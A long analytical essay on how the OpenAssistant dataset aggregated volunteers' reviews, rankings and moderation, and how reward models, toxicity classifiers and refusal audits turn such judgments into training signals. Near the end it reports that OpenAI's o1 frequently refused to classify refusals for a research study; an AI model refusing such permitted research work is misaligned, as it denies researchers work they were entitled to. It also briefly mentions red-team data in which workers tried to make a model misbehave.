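The OpenAssistant site settled most disagreements by counting votes and left the rest to whichever moderator looked at the message. Suppose Anna's reply to the man with motor neurone disease lists countries and includes warnings, while Ben's refuses and gives a helpline number. Three other volunteers review each reply, and then three volunteers rank the two against each other. A moderator can delete either reply at any time. None of these people has to discuss the case with the others.

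### The published settings

Kilcher and colleagues list the settings that controlled this process. The following ones matter most for judgments of harm:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Reviews per message | 3 |
| Acceptance threshold | 0.6 |
| Red flags that trigger automatic deletion | more than 4 |
| Volunteers skipping a message before the software halts the conversation | more than 25 |
| Replies per message | at most 2 |
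| Rankings per set of replies | 3 |
| Share of reviews asking for all labels, for opening prompts and assistant replies | 100% |
| Share of reviews asking for all labels, for follow-up user messages | 10% |

The team changed the settings during collection, and this list probably describes the site after OASST1 was finished, because the same paper covers a model trained on an export from 2 June 2023, seven weeks after OASST1 collection stopped. The arithmetic below therefore shows how the rules worked, but not exactly how they treated any particular message.

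### Two approvals out of three

With three reviewers, a threshold of 0.6 means that two must approve, since two out of three is 0.67 and one out of three is 0.33. If 30% of volunteers would object to a message, its chance of acceptance is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

This calculation assumes that each reviewer either approves or objects, that the site draws reviewers at random from all volunteers, and that they judge independently. Random selection is doubtful for the smaller languages, since only a handful of people can have reviewed the 19 messages in Slovak. If three reviewers always agreed, the chance of acceptance would be 0.70, which isn't very different from the result for independent reviewers, but the same few people's tastes would decide every case.

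Voting in groups of three exaggerates the majority's view. A message that 10% of volunteers oppose is accepted 97% of the time, while one that 70% oppose is accepted 22% of the time. If 30% oppose a message, it is accepted 78% of the time, and in more than half of those cases (0.441 out of 0.784) one reviewer would have objected and been outvoted. Had the team set the threshold at 0.7 instead of 0.6, any single reviewer could have blocked a message, and the chance of acceptance in the 30% example would have dropped to 34%.

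Acceptance most likely depended on reviewers' labels for spam and language, not harm. Kilcher and colleagues don't specify which labels counted toward the threshold, but they do say that the site automatically removed messages that several users had flagged as spam, whereas the harm tags only alerted a moderator. According to OpenAssistant's dataset card, a wrong language tag was also a frequent reason for deletion. In a copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, one reply has three judgments each on spam, language and quality but only two on each of the harm tags. An automatic vote could hardly rely on questions that some reviewers didn't answer. Judging by the complaint on LAION's forum, the spam question was compulsory.

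Even so, reviewers may have used the spam question to vote against harmful messages. The guidelines defined spam as unrelated text, but Kilcher and colleagues describe the question more broadly, as whether a message is unsuitable for the dataset, for instance because of obvious spam or trolling. A reviewer who found Anna's list of countries unconscionable could call it unsuitable under the broader description, but not under the guidelines, because the list plainly answers what the man asked.

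Reviewers also partly selected themselves. On its help page *Classifying an assistant reply*, LAION told reviewers to skip any reply whose accuracy they couldn't determine. Most people who reviewed Anna's list would therefore have thought they knew European law on assisted suicide, and they may well have had stronger opinions about it than the average volunteer.

### When a harm tag reached a moderator

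The harm tags served more to alert moderators than to count reviewers' opinions. If one tag was enough to bring in a moderator, a minority of volunteers could easily get an assistant reply a second look. For example, if 30% of volunteers would tag a reply, at least one of three reviewers would do so 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³).

A follow-up message in the user's role was much less likely to receive a harm tag, because reviewers were asked for the full set of labels in only one review in ten. Assuming the harm tags belonged to the optional part, each reviewer had a 3% chance of both seeing the question and applying the tag, which gives a 9% chance that at least one of three reviewers would do so. For 73% of these messages (0.9³), none of the three reviewers would have been asked for the full set. Volunteers could still add labels on their own initiative, but a follow-up message may lack a harm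 tag only because nobody had to check it for harm.

The team had some reason to spend less effort here. Training adjusts the model only on the assistant's replies, so an offensive follow-up question does less damage than an offensive answer. But the man's second question about assisted suicide would have been a follow-up message, and part of the disagreement is whether such questions belong in the dataset.

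### Flags and skipped messages

A fifth red flag automatically deleted a reply or, if the flagged message was an opening prompt, ended the whole conversation. Because the rule used the number of flags rather than the share of viewers who flagged, it was much stricter on opening prompts, which more people saw, than on final replies. Kilcher and colleagues mention that an opening prompt may support several dozen tasks, so several dozen people could see it, while perhaps eight see the last reply in a conversation. If one person in ten would flag either message, a prompt seen by 40 people would get five or more flags 37% of the time, while a reply seen by eight would get them less than once in 2,000 cases.

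The site also halted a conversation if more than 25 volunteers skipped a message. A volunteer might skip because they didn't know the answer, found the question distasteful or just wanted an easier one. If each volunteer had a one in ten chance of replying, only 6% of prompts would be skipped 26 times in a row, compared with 59% if the chance were one in fifty. When someone did reply, the dataset contains that answer but not the reluctance of those who skipped. Volunteers who skipped a prompt because they thought an assistant should leave the subject alone therefore had no influence on the reply.

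LAION's *Get Message Tree State*, part of the site's software documentation, lists ten possible states for a conversation. One is "halted by moderator", which the software also used for the automatic rule, and another is "aborted low grade". Neither name gives a reason, so the state alone doesn't show whether a conversation ended because volunteers considered it dangerous or because it was dull.

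### Moderators and the Trollboard

Moderators could delete single messages at their own discretion and could also remove everything a user had written. Kilcher and colleagues mention no appeal process and no requirement that moderators give reasons. Volunteers could report a message to the moderators on the site or in the community chat.

The moderators were few compared with the users, and a page called the Trollboard helped them decide where to look. It ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes their contributions received. Kilcher and colleagues considered it effective because the whole community helped find bad contributions. But they describe the score only as an aggregate. If it was a simple total, someone who wrote 1,000 messages and drew complaints about 30 of them would rank above a troll who wrote 20 offensive ones. The power users who supplied much of the dataset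 would then have had the most reason to worry about complaints.

Deleting everything a user contributed makes sense when that person pastes insults into every box. The team also banned people who posted text from ChatGPT and deleted their contributions. LAION told reviewers to penalise replies that another chatbot had written. It suggested using an automatic detector, but warned that such tools can mistake human writing for a chatbot's. In early 2023, a polite refusal with a helpline number looked very much like ChatGPT's writing, so Ben could have aroused suspicion even if he had written every word of his reply himself.

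An automatic detector rated the deleted messages as more toxic on average than those that stayed, which is a partial measure of how well moderation worked. Such scores can't show whether moderators treated cases like Anna's and Ben's consistently.

### Points that depended on other people's approval

The site held back a large part of the points for a task until other users had reacted to the volunteer's work. A reply earned more if others judged it not to be spam and ranked it highly, and its author could lose points if they labelled it spam or voted it down by consensus. A progress bar under the text box encouraged longer messages, and a short refusal would not have filled it.

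This gave volunteers a reason to write what they expected others to like. If 70% of rankers prefer an answer with a warning and 30% prefer a refusal, then by the same arithmetic as before, a panel of three puts the answer first 78% of the time and the refusal 22%. A volunteer who believes in refusing would win more than three times as often by writing the answer. The minority gets a smaller share of the top places than its share of the volunteers, and its members may stop writing refusals altogether if they care about points.

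The project had good reason to screen contributions somehow, since anyone could join and a persistent troll could otherwise have written much of the dataset. Its early plan, in a document titled Open Assistant, assumed there would be "unreliable potentially malicious users" and called for several independent votes on every set of replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, the philosophers González Barman, Lohse and de Regt likewise warn of malicious raters who reward clearly unethical replies.

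But the same philosophers argue that a model's answers can become balanced even if individual raters aren't, as long as people with definite and differing views all contribute. They add that people outside the mainstream often notice assumptions that everyone else shares. Moderators can't tell such a person from a troll by down-votes alone. They have to read the message, and the site had too few moderators to read everything.

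However, the site could have taken points away for spam without also awarding them for agreeing with the rankers. Rewarding high ranks presumably produced better-researched answers on subjects such as chemistry, where rankers could check the facts, but it mostly favored the popular opinion on whether to tell a dying man where assisted suicide is legal.

It is unclear whether volunteers conformed. The points could not be exchanged for anything outside the site, and many people may have ignored them. A researcher could test for conformity in the released files by checking whether people whose early refusals ranked last wrote fewer refusals afterwards.

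### How the site merged rankings

After the replies passed review, three volunteers ranked them and could also mark them all as factually incorrect. Kilcher and colleagues mention no similar option for marking them all as harmful, so a volunteer who thought every reply was harmful still had to rank one first or skip the task.

To merge the rankings, the team used a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987. It works as follows:

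1. For every pair of replies, count how many rankers prefer each one.
2. Sort the winning preferences by the number of rankers behind them.
3. Accept them one at a time, starting with the strongest, but skip any that would contradict those already accepted.
4. Read off the final order.

Suppose three volunteers have written a refusal, an answer with a warning, and a plain answer. Two rankers prefer the warning, then the plain answer, then the refusal. The third puts the refusal first, then the warning, then the plain answer. All three rank the warning above the plain answer, and two of the three rank both answers above the refusal. The final order is therefore warning, plain answer, refusal. This is the same order they would have produced if all three had agreed, so it does not reflect the third ranker's preference for refusing.

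The difficult case is a cycle, in which the majorities contradict each other:

| Ranker | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Refusal | Warning | Plain answer |
| Practical | Warning | Plain answer | Refusal |
| Impatient with lectures | Plain answer | Refusal | Warning |

All three rankers are being reasonable. The last one thinks an assistant should either answer or decline, without lecturing. The rankers prefer, by two to one, the refusal to the warning, the warning to the plain answer, and the plain answer to the refusal. Because these majorities are equal, the method accepts whichever two preferences come up first and skips the third, so any of the three replies can win. The final order will always match one ranker's ballot, and the tie-break determines whose.

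Ranked pairs normally resolves a cycle by dropping its weakest preference. That never helps with three rankers, because every cycle of three replies is a three-way tie. If all three preferred A to B, while two preferred B to C and two preferred C to A, at least one person would hold both of the last two preferences and so prefer B to A, contradicting the unanimous preference for A. Among odd-sized panels, the smallest that can produce a single weakest preference has seven rankers. For example, with three cautious rankers, two practical ones and two who dislike lectures, the refusal beats the warning five to two, the warning beats the plain answer five to two, and the plain answer beats the refusal four to three. The method drops that last result and ranks the refusal first.

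Kilcher and colleagues don't say how their variant breaks ties. An unrelated program, documented in Docs.rs' *wybr 0.0.6*, first compares the number of opposing votes and then uses a pseudo-random order. In the cycle above, the opposing votes are equal too, so under that rule the pseudo-random order would decide whether the dataset recommends refusing.

Such cycles were probably rare. If people ranked three replies at random, one in 18 three-person panels would produce a cycle, and real rankers agree more than that. Under the published limit of two replies per message, cycles couldn't occur at all, and the method amounted to a simple majority vote. Outvoted rankers are therefore a much more common problem than cycles.

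### From a split vote to a score

The reward model learns from the merged order. Its training loss for a pair is −log σ(d), where d is the score of the preferred reply minus the score of the other. Here σ(d) is also the model's predicted probability that a person will prefer the first of these replies.

Imagine that two of three rankers chose Anna's reply over Ben's, and that the team had kept all three votes. The average loss would be

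−(2/3) log σ(d) − (1/3) log σ(−d)

This loss is smallest when σ(d) = 2/3, which gives a gap of d = ln 2, or about 0.69. The reward model would score Anna's reply only somewhat higher, reflecting the disagreement. After merging, the loss is just −log σ(d), which is 0.41 at a gap of 0.69 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. It keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps pushing the scores further apart, as if nobody could prefer Ben's reply. Kilcher and colleagues could add a penalty to keep the scores from diverging too much, but this limits the gaps for unanimous and split votes alike.

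The effect is weaker across a whole dataset, because a reward model can't fit each pair separately and instead learns patterns that similar pairs share. Suppose two-thirds of all volunteers prefer answers like Anna's. A panel of three will side with them in 20 cases out of 27, or 74%, and with the minority in the rest. A model that treats these cases alike will learn a gap of ln(20/7), or 1.05, instead of 0.69. Merging therefore exaggerates the majority's preference but doesn't turn it into a certainty.

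A wider gap matters in the final stage of training, where the team used reinforcement learning that penalised the assistant for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. In theory, the best result of such training multiplies the odds of one reply over another by exp(d/β), where d is the gap and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.5, a gap of 0.69 multiplies the odds of Anna's kind of answer over Ben's by four. A gap of 1.05 multiplies them by about eight, so merging the votes would have roughly doubled the majority's advantage.

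A single score may not be the right summary. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the method back to control engineering, where the goal might be to use as little energy as possible and a best solution exists. They argue that this approach is harder to justify when developers reduce many people's desires to a single function. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that a refusal has a correct score when people want different things from an assistant.

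### The Borda count

Keeping every vote would not have made aggregation neutral either. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what a reward model learns when raters differ in ways that the data don't record, such as their values or their reasons for asking. They proved that the model ranks replies by a voting rule called Borda count, which scores each reply by the share of raters who prefer it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies.

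The core of the proof is short. Let p(a, b) be the share of raters who prefer reply a to reply b, and u(a) the score that the model gives to a. At the lowest possible loss, the following holds for every reply a:

Σ σ(u(a) − u(b)) = Σ p(a, b)

Both sums run over all the other replies b. The right side is the Borda count, apart from a constant factor. The left side increases with u(a), so a reply with a higher Borda count also has a higher score. The result assumes that every pair of replies comes up equally often and that the model can give each reply any score.

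To see why this matters, take 100 volunteers. Sixty prefer the plain answer, then the warning, then the refusal. The other forty prefer the warning, then the refusal, then the plain answer. Each row shows the share who prefer that reply to the one named in the column:

| | Over plain answer | Over warning | Over refusal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Warning | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
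| Refusal | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

Sixty per cent of the volunteers consider the plain answer the best of the three, so ranked pairs would put it first. A reward model trained on the individual votes would instead score the warning highest, 0.31 above the plain answer. This result may be appealing, since no volunteer ranks the warning last. But the loss function leads to compromise over majority rule here, which the developer never chose and may not know about.

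Now suppose that nobody writes refusals. Only the plain answer and the warning are left, and the plain answer wins by 60 to 40, although no volunteer has changed their mind. OpenAssistant's rule against prompts that force a refusal could have had a similar side effect. If it led to fewer refusals among the replies, it may also have changed how the reward model scored warnings against plain answers.

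OpenAssistant merged the votes before training, so the theorem applies to the panels' decisions rather than to individual preferences. In the example, a panel of three prefers the plain answer to the warning 65% of the time, and prefers it to the refusal equally often. The sums become 1.30 for the plain answer and 1.35 for the warning, so the warning still wins narrowly. With panels of five, the sums would be 1.37 and 1.32, and the plain answer would win. If the volunteers had resembled these hundred, collecting three rankings instead of five would have made the reward model favour warnings.

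Later work has questioned both the theorem's assumptions and the rule itself. A real reward model can't score each reply independently, because it relies on features that replies share. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues showed that under such a restriction, training with the standard loss can rank a reply below one that every rater likes less. The Borda count doesn't make this mistake, so the theorem describes a best case in this respect.

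*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) raises a different problem, which is that near-copies of a reply can change the scores of the others. If a second volunteer adds an almost identical refusal to the example, the sums become 1.8 for the plain answer and 2.4 for the warning, so the warning's lead triples. Tideman designed ranked pairs to resist such copies. OpenAssistant's rankings had this protection within each set of replies, but the reward model then compared replies across thousands of sets and could lose it. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang propose giving similar replies less weight in training.

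Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed keeping the disagreement visible with a model that estimates a range of scores for each reply. A wide range suggests that raters want different things. A developer can then make the assistant avoid replies that some raters would score very badly. That is also a value judgment, and one that favours caution, but the developer makes it deliberately.

### What the released averages hide

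For each label, OpenAssistant released an average score and the number of raters, which limits how far anyone can redo the aggregation from the published data. The sample message on the dataset card has a violence score of 0.16 from three raters, which is presumably 0.167 cut short. If the five points of the scale stand for 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the three ratings must add up to 0.5. Either one person gave a moderate rating and two saw no violence, or two gave mild ratings and one saw none. The published data therefore doesn't show whether most of the raters saw any violence in the message.

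Three people can rate a message on this scale in 35 combinations, ignoring who gave which rating, but the average can take only 13 values. An average of 0.5 is the most ambiguous because it fits five combinations. For example, all three people may have chosen the middle of the scale, or one may have chosen the bottom, one the middle and one the top.

Yes-or-no tags lose less information when averaged. A hate speech score of 0.333 from three people means that one applied the tag and two didn't. The rankings lose the most, because the file records only each reply's final position, so a two-to-one vote looks the same as a unanimous one.

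Unlike the messages, the labels carry no identifier for the people who gave them. A researcher can count the lone objections to hate speech, but can't tell whether one volunteer raised them all or hundreds of volunteers raised one each.

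## What the released data contain and which judgments were borrowed

Kilcher and colleagues also compared the volunteers' labels and deletions with scores from Detoxify, a free program that rates a text from 0 to 1 in categories such as insult and obscenity. Detoxify handles only some languages, so the comparison covers English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian, which account for over 83% of the messages.

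### Deleted and retained messages

The team took 74,781 messages from finished conversations and averaged the scores of deleted and retained messages separately:

| Category | Deleted (3,422 messages) | Retained (71,359 messages) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4.625% | 0.988% | 4.7 |
| Obscene | 1.965% | 0.574% | 3.4 |
| Threat | 0.411% | 0.102% | 4.0 |
| Insult | 2.085% | 0.715% | 2.9 |
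| Identity attack | 0.651% | 0.121% | 5.4 |
| Sexually explicit | 1.39% | 0.177% | 7.9 |

These percentages are average scores, so the first figure doesn't mean that 4.6% of the deleted messages were toxic. "Deleted" includes messages that failed the volunteers' reviews and messages that a moderator removed by hand, so the figures combine the two groups' judgments.

Kilcher and colleagues conclude that moderation worked, since the deleted messages scored three to eight times higher than the retained ones. But they point out that the deleted messages' scores were low. Their average toxicity score was 4.625%, so fewer than one in ten scored 50% or more. If one in ten had, the average would have been at least 5%, even with all the others at zero. The averages for all six categories add up to 11.1%, so by the same reasoning at least 77% of the deleted messages scored below 50% in every category.

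Most deletions therefore had little to do with toxic language, at least as Detoxify measures it. Kilcher and colleagues suggest factual errors and poor grammar as other reasons. Wrong language tags also caused many deletions, and deleting a message removed any harmless replies below it.

Volunteers may still have deleted messages because they were harmful in other ways. The reply that called a double dose of painkillers harmless would presumably get a Detoxify score close to zero. If a reviewer rejected that reply as dangerous, it would look the same as a message rejected for bad grammar.

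Deletion removed 4.6% of the messages and 18% of the combined toxicity score, about four times what deleting the same number at random would have removed. Part of the remaining 82% of the score comes from tens of thousands of innocuous messages that score slightly above zero, so it doesn't show that 82% of the toxic messages stayed. The team warns that unsafe content may remain.

The audit left out unfinished conversations. If some of these ended because the opening prompt was offensive, the comparison is missing some of the worst prompts.

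OpenAssistant released the deleted and rejected messages in a separate file, so outsiders can check the reasons for deletion. A few people could read several hundred of them and estimate how many were dangerous, how many rude and how many merely in the wrong language.

### Agreement with a classifier

In a second comparison, Kilcher and colleagues used 115,153 messages to correlate Detoxify's six scores with three of the volunteers' tags: hate speech, sexual content and "not appropriate". They report that every tag correlated with at least one score, and every score with at least one tag. This could be true even if only six of the 18 score-tag pairs were correlated and the other twelve correlations were close to zero. An early version of the paper called the correlations and the agreement "strong", but the team later dropped the word.

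The two comparisons also rely on each other. In the first, Detoxify is the standard, and its scores are supposed to show that the volunteers moderated well. In the second, the volunteers' tags are the standard, and the team says the results partly validate automatic detection. If Detoxify and the volunteers both reacted to swearing and missed dangerous advice, both comparisons would still give favourable results.

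Detoxify's scores also reflect particular people's judgments. Its makers trained it on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and from news sites, which crowd workers had labelled for Jigsaw, a unit of Google. A correlation between its scores and the OpenAssistant volunteers' tags therefore means that the volunteers and Jigsaw's crowd workers tended to object to the same sort of text. This makes it unlikely that the volunteers applied their tags at random. But both groups could have overlooked the same harms, and neither group's opinion establishes what is harmful.

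A classifier trained on public comments may also do poorly on conversations with an assistant. For LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023), four researchers labelled real exchanges between users and the chatbot Vicuna. Classifiers trained on other toxicity datasets did much worse on these exchanges. A user who politely asks for help with something vile uses few of the words that make a comment toxic.

The OASST1 files contain both Detoxify's scores and the volunteers' labels, so a developer who filters the data has to choose between them. Removing every message with a high Detoxify score applies the judgments of Jigsaw's crowd workers, whose labels were used to train Detoxify, and ignores those of the volunteers. A developer could do this by mistake, because the files contain two values called "toxicity", one from Detoxify and one from the volunteers. The volunteers' value presumably comes from the scale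 that the guidelines call "rude/polite".

### Counting refusals

Refusals are more direct evidence because each one marks a request that a person or model declined. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) collects refusals from public instruction and preference datasets and sorts them into 16 categories. Some categories cover things an assistant can't do, and others cover refusals on ethical grounds, such as refusing to break the law or invade someone's privacy.

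OASST1 wasn't among their sources, so they give no figure for it. They list the following sources for the refusals that people then labelled:

| Source | Refusals | Who wrote the replies |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 4,894 | Various chatbots |
| OpenOrca | 1,315 | OpenAI models |
| Natural Instructions | 1,182 | Mostly people, for academic datasets |
| ShareGPT (English) | 884 | ChatGPT |
| Alpaca | 120 | An OpenAI model |
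| Dolly | 27 | Employees of the company Databricks |

Models wrote about 86% of these refusals. The imbalance is partly due to the search method. The team began with a set of known refusals, looked for texts that resembled them and had a language model check the results. This method is good at finding refusals by chatbots, which tend to use stock phrases. It more easily misses a refusal by a person who writes "I'd rather not go into that, but please ring your doctor". The counts therefore don't show how often each dataset's writers refused.

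Some developers also remove refusals from open data before releasing it, so a low count may reflect later filtering rather than the original writers' views. The refusals that remained in the collection included none about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although few subjects give a stronger reason to refuse.

People often disagreed about why an assistant had refused. Most of the 8,650 refusals went to one of eight annotators, who corrected a label suggested by the model GPT-4o. Four annotators also labelled 501 of them independently, without seeing any suggestion. To measure agreement, von Recum and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

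α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, so α is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Between individual annotators, α ranged from 0.42 to 0.59. All four annotators agreed on a single category for 27% of the refusals, and at least three chose the same category for more than 70%. For about one refusal in ten, the four together used four or more different categories.

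The team had deliberately picked unusual examples, so ordinary refusals would probably have produced less disagreement. Many of the replies also gave no reason for refusing. If Ben had told the man with motor neurone disease only that he couldn't help with that, one annotator might have filed his reply under law and another under dangerous information. A third might have thought he didn't know which countries allow assisted suicide. These annotators would have disagreed about Ben's motive, but the study deliberately did not address whether he should have refused.

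Counting the refusals in OASST1 would be feasible. The full release has 69,614 assistant messages. If around 5% of them were refusals, a random sample of about 1,800 would estimate the share to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The readers would need several languages, since fewer than half of the messages are in English. They would also have to decide whether to count evasive replies, such as the one in LAION's wood-burning example, where the assistant never says no. Von Recum and colleagues exclude replies that fail to do what the user asked but don't explicitly decline, so much of OpenAssistant's caution might not count as refusal under their definition.

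### An audit of values

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, tried to measure the values in preference data more broadly. They drew up a list of seven groups of values from the philosophical literature, and five researchers used it to label 6,501 items from Anthropic's preference data:

| Value | Share of the 6,501 items |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
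| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

The researchers agreed with each other much more than the refusal annotators did, with an alpha of 0.85 on 200 items. But they had first held several rounds of discussion and practice, so the figure partly measures how well they had learned a common method.

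They then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to three complete datasets. People checked 500 of its results and judged 84% of the labels correct. Wisdom and knowledge were the most common in all three datasets, with 34% of the preferred replies in Anthropic's data, 67% in a set of replies by GPT-4 and 78% in OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons. Justice and rights were the least common in all three, at under 2%. Obi and colleagues worry that models trained on such data will handle questions of justice badly.

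However, the audit may have measured what people asked about more than what they valued. A question about where to get a flu vaccination counts as information seeking, whatever the assistant replies. In one item that the researchers put under civility, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women. Anthropic's raters preferred the reply in which the assistant suggests redefining the word "woman". The label describes the moral subject of the exchange, but the preferred reply is not a good example of civility.

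The figures for Anthropic's rejected replies support this reading:

| Value | Preferred replies | Rejected replies |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% |

For these three values, preferred and rejected replies have practically no average difference that a reward model could learn from. Labels could still differ within individual pairs, but any such differences cancelled out across the pairs.

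The classifier's design may explain part of this. Its input was limited to 128 tokens, roughly the first hundred words. In Anthropic's data, the two conversations in a pair are identical until the final reply, so in a long conversation the input may have been cut off before the replies the rater was comparing.

Obi and colleagues didn't audit OASST1 either. A better way to apply their method there would be to label only the replies and compare those ranked first with those ranked last. This would show which values the volunteers favoured among the replies available to them. The current method would mostly show which topics they liked to ask about, such as physics and cookery.

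### What LAION's moderation set borrowed

LAION's community produced other datasets besides OASST1. In March 2023, a month before OASST1's release, *The OIG Dataset* (Nguyen, Suri and colleagues, 2023) presented a collection of 43 million instructions. The collection grew out of OpenAssistant's working group, and the two teams overlapped. But the OIG team assembled almost all of it by reworking existing data with software, while OpenAssistant asked people to write new conversations.

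A smaller set called OIG-moderation accompanied it. Its purpose was to train a separate model that labels messages as, for instance, hateful, sexual or in need of intervention. According to LAION's *Open Instruction Generalist*, the first version had 66,000 entries and the second 134,000. Volunteers created part of the set and drew the rest from public datasets, which they curated and modified. Much of it therefore contained judgments that other people had already made:

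| Material | Who made the original judgments |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's red-team conversations | Paid workers who tried to make a model misbehave and rated their own success |
| Anthropic's harmlessness data | Paid workers who compared pairs of replies |
| ProsocialDialog | Paid crowd workers who rated and answered troubling remarks, many of them written by GPT-3 |
| Civil Comments | Crowd workers who rated readers' comments on news sites |
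| Prompts from LAION's community | Presumably the volunteers who contributed them |
| Messages about depression | Nobody, message by message: software built them from a list of words |

Civil Comments is also one of the collections used to train Detoxify. If someone had used Detoxify to check a moderation model trained on this set, they would have been comparing two models trained on the same crowd workers' opinions.

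Some entries combined several people's judgments. Nguyen and colleagues added ProsocialDialog's tags to Anthropic's red-team conversations, so one group had written and rated the conversations and another had developed the tags. Another example is the set of Reddit confessions that ES contributed to OpenAssistant's repository. They followed ProsocialDialog's format, and their confidence scores suggest that a classifier assigned the labels.

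Borrowed ratings can also lose their meaning when reused. For a part of OIG meant to teach harmless replies, Nguyen and colleagues took Anthropic's red-team conversations and kept those rated 0, 1 or 2 on a scale on which 4 was the worst. They then discarded everything after the first exchange, although Anthropic's workers had rated whole conversations. If a worker opened with a harmless question and later got the model to say something very harmful, the filter would have removed a good first answer. A rating of 2 is also the middle of the scale, so some of the conversations kept as harmless were ones in which workers had partly succeeded in making the model misbehave. The volunteers chose this cut-off themselves, and so decided how much misbehaviour to tolerate.

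### Leaving the choice to each provider

Nguyen and colleagues argued that what people find acceptable varies with country, locality and age, and that developers shouldn't impose one group's norms on another. They proposed having a model label each message and letting whoever runs the chatbot choose which labels to block. One provider could permit sexual content but block requests for personal information, while another could let its users choose, for example through parental controls. The researchers hoped the system would eventually adapt to each locality, or even to each user.

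Together, a company that hosts open models, trained *GPT-JT-Moderation-6B v1* on the first version of the data. The model reads the user's question and the chatbot's answer and assigns one of five labels: casual, possibly needs caution, probably needs caution, needs caution, or needs intervention. For instance, "I want to call in sick" is casual. When the model intervenes, it replaces the chatbot's answer with a notice that the request could not be answered.

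The plan has a clear advantage over training refusals into the chatbot. A hospice and a school could use the same assistant without retraining it. The hospice could let it answer the man with motor neurone disease while the school blocked the question, and each would know which rule it had chosen.

But a provider can choose only among distinctions that the labellers made. The five caution labels, which come from ProsocialDialog, rate how worrying a message is but don't record why. If a question about assisted suicide and a question about beating a dog both count as "needs caution", the hospice can't use the labels to allow one and block the other. What its threshold blocks also depends on what ProsocialDialog's crowd workers found worrying. The intermediate labels seem to reflect split votes among the three workers who rated each remark, so a provider who blocks everything from "probably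 needs caution" upwards is in effect choosing how many of the three must object.

The plan also shifts power from volunteers to providers. OpenAssistant's guidelines favoured warnings so that the user could decide, whereas with Together's model the provider decides and the user learns only that the request could not be answered. Nguyen and colleagues intended to let users adjust some of the settings, but a provider worried about complaints has little reason to offer that option.

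### Text from ChatGPT

OpenAI's judgments reached OpenAssistant's models in two ways, one deliberate and one against the rules. The deliberate one was the choice of training data. Kilcher and colleagues trained the twenty-language Falcon model on 88,407 examples. Of these, 29,899 came from OpenAssistant's conversations and 16,963 came from the collection used to train Vicuna, made up of ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online.

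In those conversations, users wrote the requests and ChatGPT wrote the replies. Whether ChatGPT refused, warned or simply answered depended on how OpenAI had trained it, and therefore on OpenAI's rules and the people the company paid to apply them. Users also judged which conversations to share, and may well have preferred impressive or funny ones to those in which ChatGPT refused their requests.

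ChatGPT's share of the refusals may have been larger than its share of the examples. OpenAssistant supplied about 1.8 times as many examples as the Vicuna collection, so if ChatGPT refused more than 1.8 times as often as the volunteers, it wrote most of the refusals in these two sources. That seems likely, because volunteers weren't supposed to write prompts that force a refusal and ChatGPT's users had no such rule. It would not hold if someone had first removed the refusals from the Vicuna collection.

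Contributors could also bring in borrowed judgments by copying text from language models. The OpenAssistant team banned people who did this, searched for phrases such as "knowledge cutoff after September 2021", and relied on volunteers to vote down generic text. It acknowledged that these measures could not catch everything and that the data might need more filtering.

The search for stock phrases probably removed many of the copied refusals but few of the copied answers. In early 2023, ChatGPT often began a refusal by describing itself as a language model, but it usually gave a recipe or a list of exercises without doing so. A model trained on the remaining copied text may learn ChatGPT's habit of adding caveats to an answer, but that text probably contains relatively few of ChatGPT's refusals.

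OASST1 marks 8,576 messages as machine-written. One of the project's own early models wrote the sample shown on OpenAssistant's dataset card. If all 8,576 messages were assistant replies, they made up 12% of the replies in the full release. Volunteers labelled and ranked such replies like any others, so people judged this text even though they didn't write it. Unlike pasted text, these messages are easy to remove because the file identifies the model that wrote them.

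### Safety data written by models

Developers now openly have a stronger model write the examples, which OpenAssistant's volunteers weren't allowed to do. Von Recum and colleagues produced 104,000 artificial refusals this way, which shows how quickly it can be done. They divided their categories into 992 specific scenarios and had a language model write requests and refusals for most of them. They then varied the wording, for instance with slang or spelling mistakes, to turn these into about 7.17 million pairs. By comparison, their eight annotators had labelled 8,650 real refusals.

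In such data, people choose the scenarios, and the model's output sets the standard for a proper refusal. Sometimes the model also determines what counts as harmful. In 2022, Anthropic described a method in which a model checks replies against a written list of principles. Von Recum and colleagues object that the method's instructions use vague adjectives such as "toxic" and "dangerous", so the judgment depends on how the model interprets them. Anthropic also hasn't released the individual judgments, so outsiders can't see how the model applied the published principles.

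Besides cost, a good reason to use models for this work is that it can spare people from disturbing material. Ziems and colleagues point out that people who test and moderate models often spend long periods with such material, which raises serious concerns about their mental health.

The main objection is that a model may not interpret a case as people do. When von Recum and colleagues had language models classify 501 refusals that four people had labelled, the best model chose the majority's category only 52% of the time. Guessing would have matched it about 6% of the time, and the people often disagreed with each other. The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. The team couldn't test OpenAI's o1 because it frequently refused to classify the refusals.

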